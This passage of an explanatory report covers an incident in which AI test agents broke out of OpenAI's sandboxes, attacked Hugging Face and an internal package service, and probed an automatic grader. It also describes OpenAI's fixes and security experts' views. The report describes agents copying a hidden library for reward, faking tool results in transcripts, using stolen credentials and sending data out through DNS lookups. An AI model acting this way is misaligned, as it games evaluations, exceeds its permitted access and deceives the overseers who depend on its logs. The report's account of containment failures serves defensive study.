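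Wijk and colleagues found instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic grader worked, and less to steal answers. Most agents already had the correct flag, because the benchmark's public code showed how to compute it. But they had also read that the grader would check whether they had found the flag by the intended method, so they looked for a way to make a false solution seem genuine. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they had, and breaking into Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

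This account fits the agents' messages better than the explanation that they were only looking for answers, and OpenAI's August summary includes much of it. If the account is right, hiding the answers would not have removed the motive, because the agents also wanted information about the grader.

### Separate protection for answers and graders

OpenAI found a similar problem while training the research model. An agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs with those of its own version. A flaw in the setup let the agent write files into the environment where the library was stored, which gave it access to the original. The agent copied the original into its submission and received a reward.

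Training strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, so a leak of this kind spoils one score and can also teach the model to look for similar leaks. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the environment became more common over part of one training run that contributed to the research model.

The agent could reach the hidden library because the comparison tool connected the library's environment to the agent's. Such a tool only needs to accept an input and return an output. The agents also interfered, or tried to interfere, with other parts of the tests, and each part needs to be isolated separately.

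| Part of the test | What agents did | What would protect it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference program | Copied it through the comparison tool | A separate machine that accepts inputs and returns only outputs |
| Answers | Computed flags from public code | A new secret for each run, stored outside the sandbox |
| Program under test | Put an altered copy in the package service under a trusted name | Storage that agents cannot write to |
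| Grader | Tried to insert code into its container | Grading in a fresh environment after the agent has stopped |
| Record of actions | Made some commands appear different from the ones that ran | A second record made outside the sandbox |

OpenAI found no evidence that any run used the altered program. The accounts of the last row conflict. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, but Wijk and colleagues found false tool results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%), although the cases they saw were small tests. In one example, the transcript shows a harmless command but a different one ran. Their finding is specific enough to take seriously, and it suggests that a log kept outside the sandbox, as in Claude Managed Agents, may still contain false results that the sandbox returned.

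### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July OpenAI required all runs on the research platform to use microVMs, cut off their outbound network access and blocked their access to Artifactory, which it later removed. Its longer-term plan has four main parts:

- **Virtual machines:** risky code must run in a sandbox based on a virtual machine.
- **Two network layers:** the sandbox and the surrounding cluster each enforce their own limits on where code can connect.
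- **Supporting services:** OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing any service that these sandboxes can still contact.
- **Fixed boundaries:** neither the agent's code nor a compromised service may change its own network rules or open a new way out.

Virtual machines make the host harder to attack, but the third change deals most directly with what happened in July. Two independent network layers protect against a mistake in one only if the other does not have the same mistake. If both had listed the package service as an approved destination, the agents could have passed through both.

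The fourth change addresses a weakness in network rules, which give little protection if the code they restrict can get permission to change them. On 19 July, agents that had taken over part of the research cluster used stolen credentials to create public entry points in OpenAI's cloud network, which may have exposed some internal systems to the internet.

OpenAI also now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models during training and tests that use tools. It estimates that this system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The system may give less warning of other incidents, because OpenAI improved its detection of this behaviour after it knew what to look for. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and harness from OpenAI's public products reduced the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100, but this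 protection depends on the model's behaviour.

These measures have slowed OpenAI's research. In late August its largest planned training run of this type was still on hold, and some other work could not resume until OpenAI had upgraded the systems involved.

### Poor configuration or inadequate sandboxes

Several security practitioners blame OpenAI's set-up. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls the incident a classic isolation failure because every supposedly isolated agent could reach one shared component with network access. Designers of modern sandboxes, such as those in web browsers, assume that someone will eventually break them and plan to limit the damage, but Horatau argues that OpenAI did not. *AI vendors can't be trusted to secure their systems* cites a TechCrunch article that attributes the break-in to human error at OpenAI.

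In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) criticises OpenAI for rebuilding the package service without fixing a weeks-old flaw in its Linux kernel. OpenAI confirms that on 19 July agents used a recently published kernel flaw to escape one of the service's containers and take control of the machine it ran on.

Other practitioners doubt that even well-maintained ordinary sandboxes can hold such models. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) writes that this approach "won't work", citing the three virtual machine escapes that Trail of Bits reported. Faster updates would have blocked the first two escapes, which relied on flaws that were already public or already fixed in newer versions of the software. But after the tester rebuilt the virtual machine software from the latest source code, the agent found several unknown flaws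 and escaped again.

The agent crashed the host machine but did not escape Firecracker, though Trail of Bits says it might have with more time. The company recommends combining a minimal sandbox with limited permissions, active monitoring, a time limit for the agent and a clean environment for each use.

Poor configuration explains much of what happened at OpenAI. The package service accepted messages from agents that only needed packages, many runs shared a credential, a known flaw went unpatched, and staff let the tests continue after an alert. OpenAI could have fixed all of this without new technology.

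Configuration was only part of the problem, because the agents also found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. OpenAI's repairs in early July closed the routes it had identified. The agents' first three attempts to get out through the rebuilt service failed, but they succeeded less than two days after the service came online. Fixing known flaws one at a time is therefore a weak defence against agents that can keep finding new ones.

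The incident and the Trail of Bits test show that a designer should expect unknown flaws in any complex service an agent can contact, and should ensure that breaking one service does not open a path to the internet. Neither shows that a strong model could escape from a minimal virtual machine with no shared services. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) treats the two explanations as compatible, describing the incident as a major security failure with much more general implications.

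Green mentions similar incidents at Anthropic and Google, which makes it less likely that OpenAI was unusually careless, although several companies may have made the same mistakes. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model after another incident, in which an agent used domain name lookups to contact an outside chatbot. Such lookups had also carried data out of AgentCore. OpenAI's new network controls either missed this route or did not yet cover that training run.

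The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) distinguishes whether an agent can reach a resource from what it may do there. OpenAI's network rules controlled which resources agents could reach, but the package service needed much stricter limits on what agents could do with it.

Green, quoted in Willison (2026), warns that personal assistants could also pass instructions to one another through email, Slack or shared documents, as OpenAI's agents did through the package service. The result could be a worm, a malicious message that takes over one agent and makes it send the message on to others. OpenAI's researchers have found that models will spread such messages, though Green knew of no case outside testing. OpenAI could take the package service away from its test agents, but an assistant that handles someone's email needs access to it. Its owner can only limit whom it may write to and what it may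 do in response to messages it reads.
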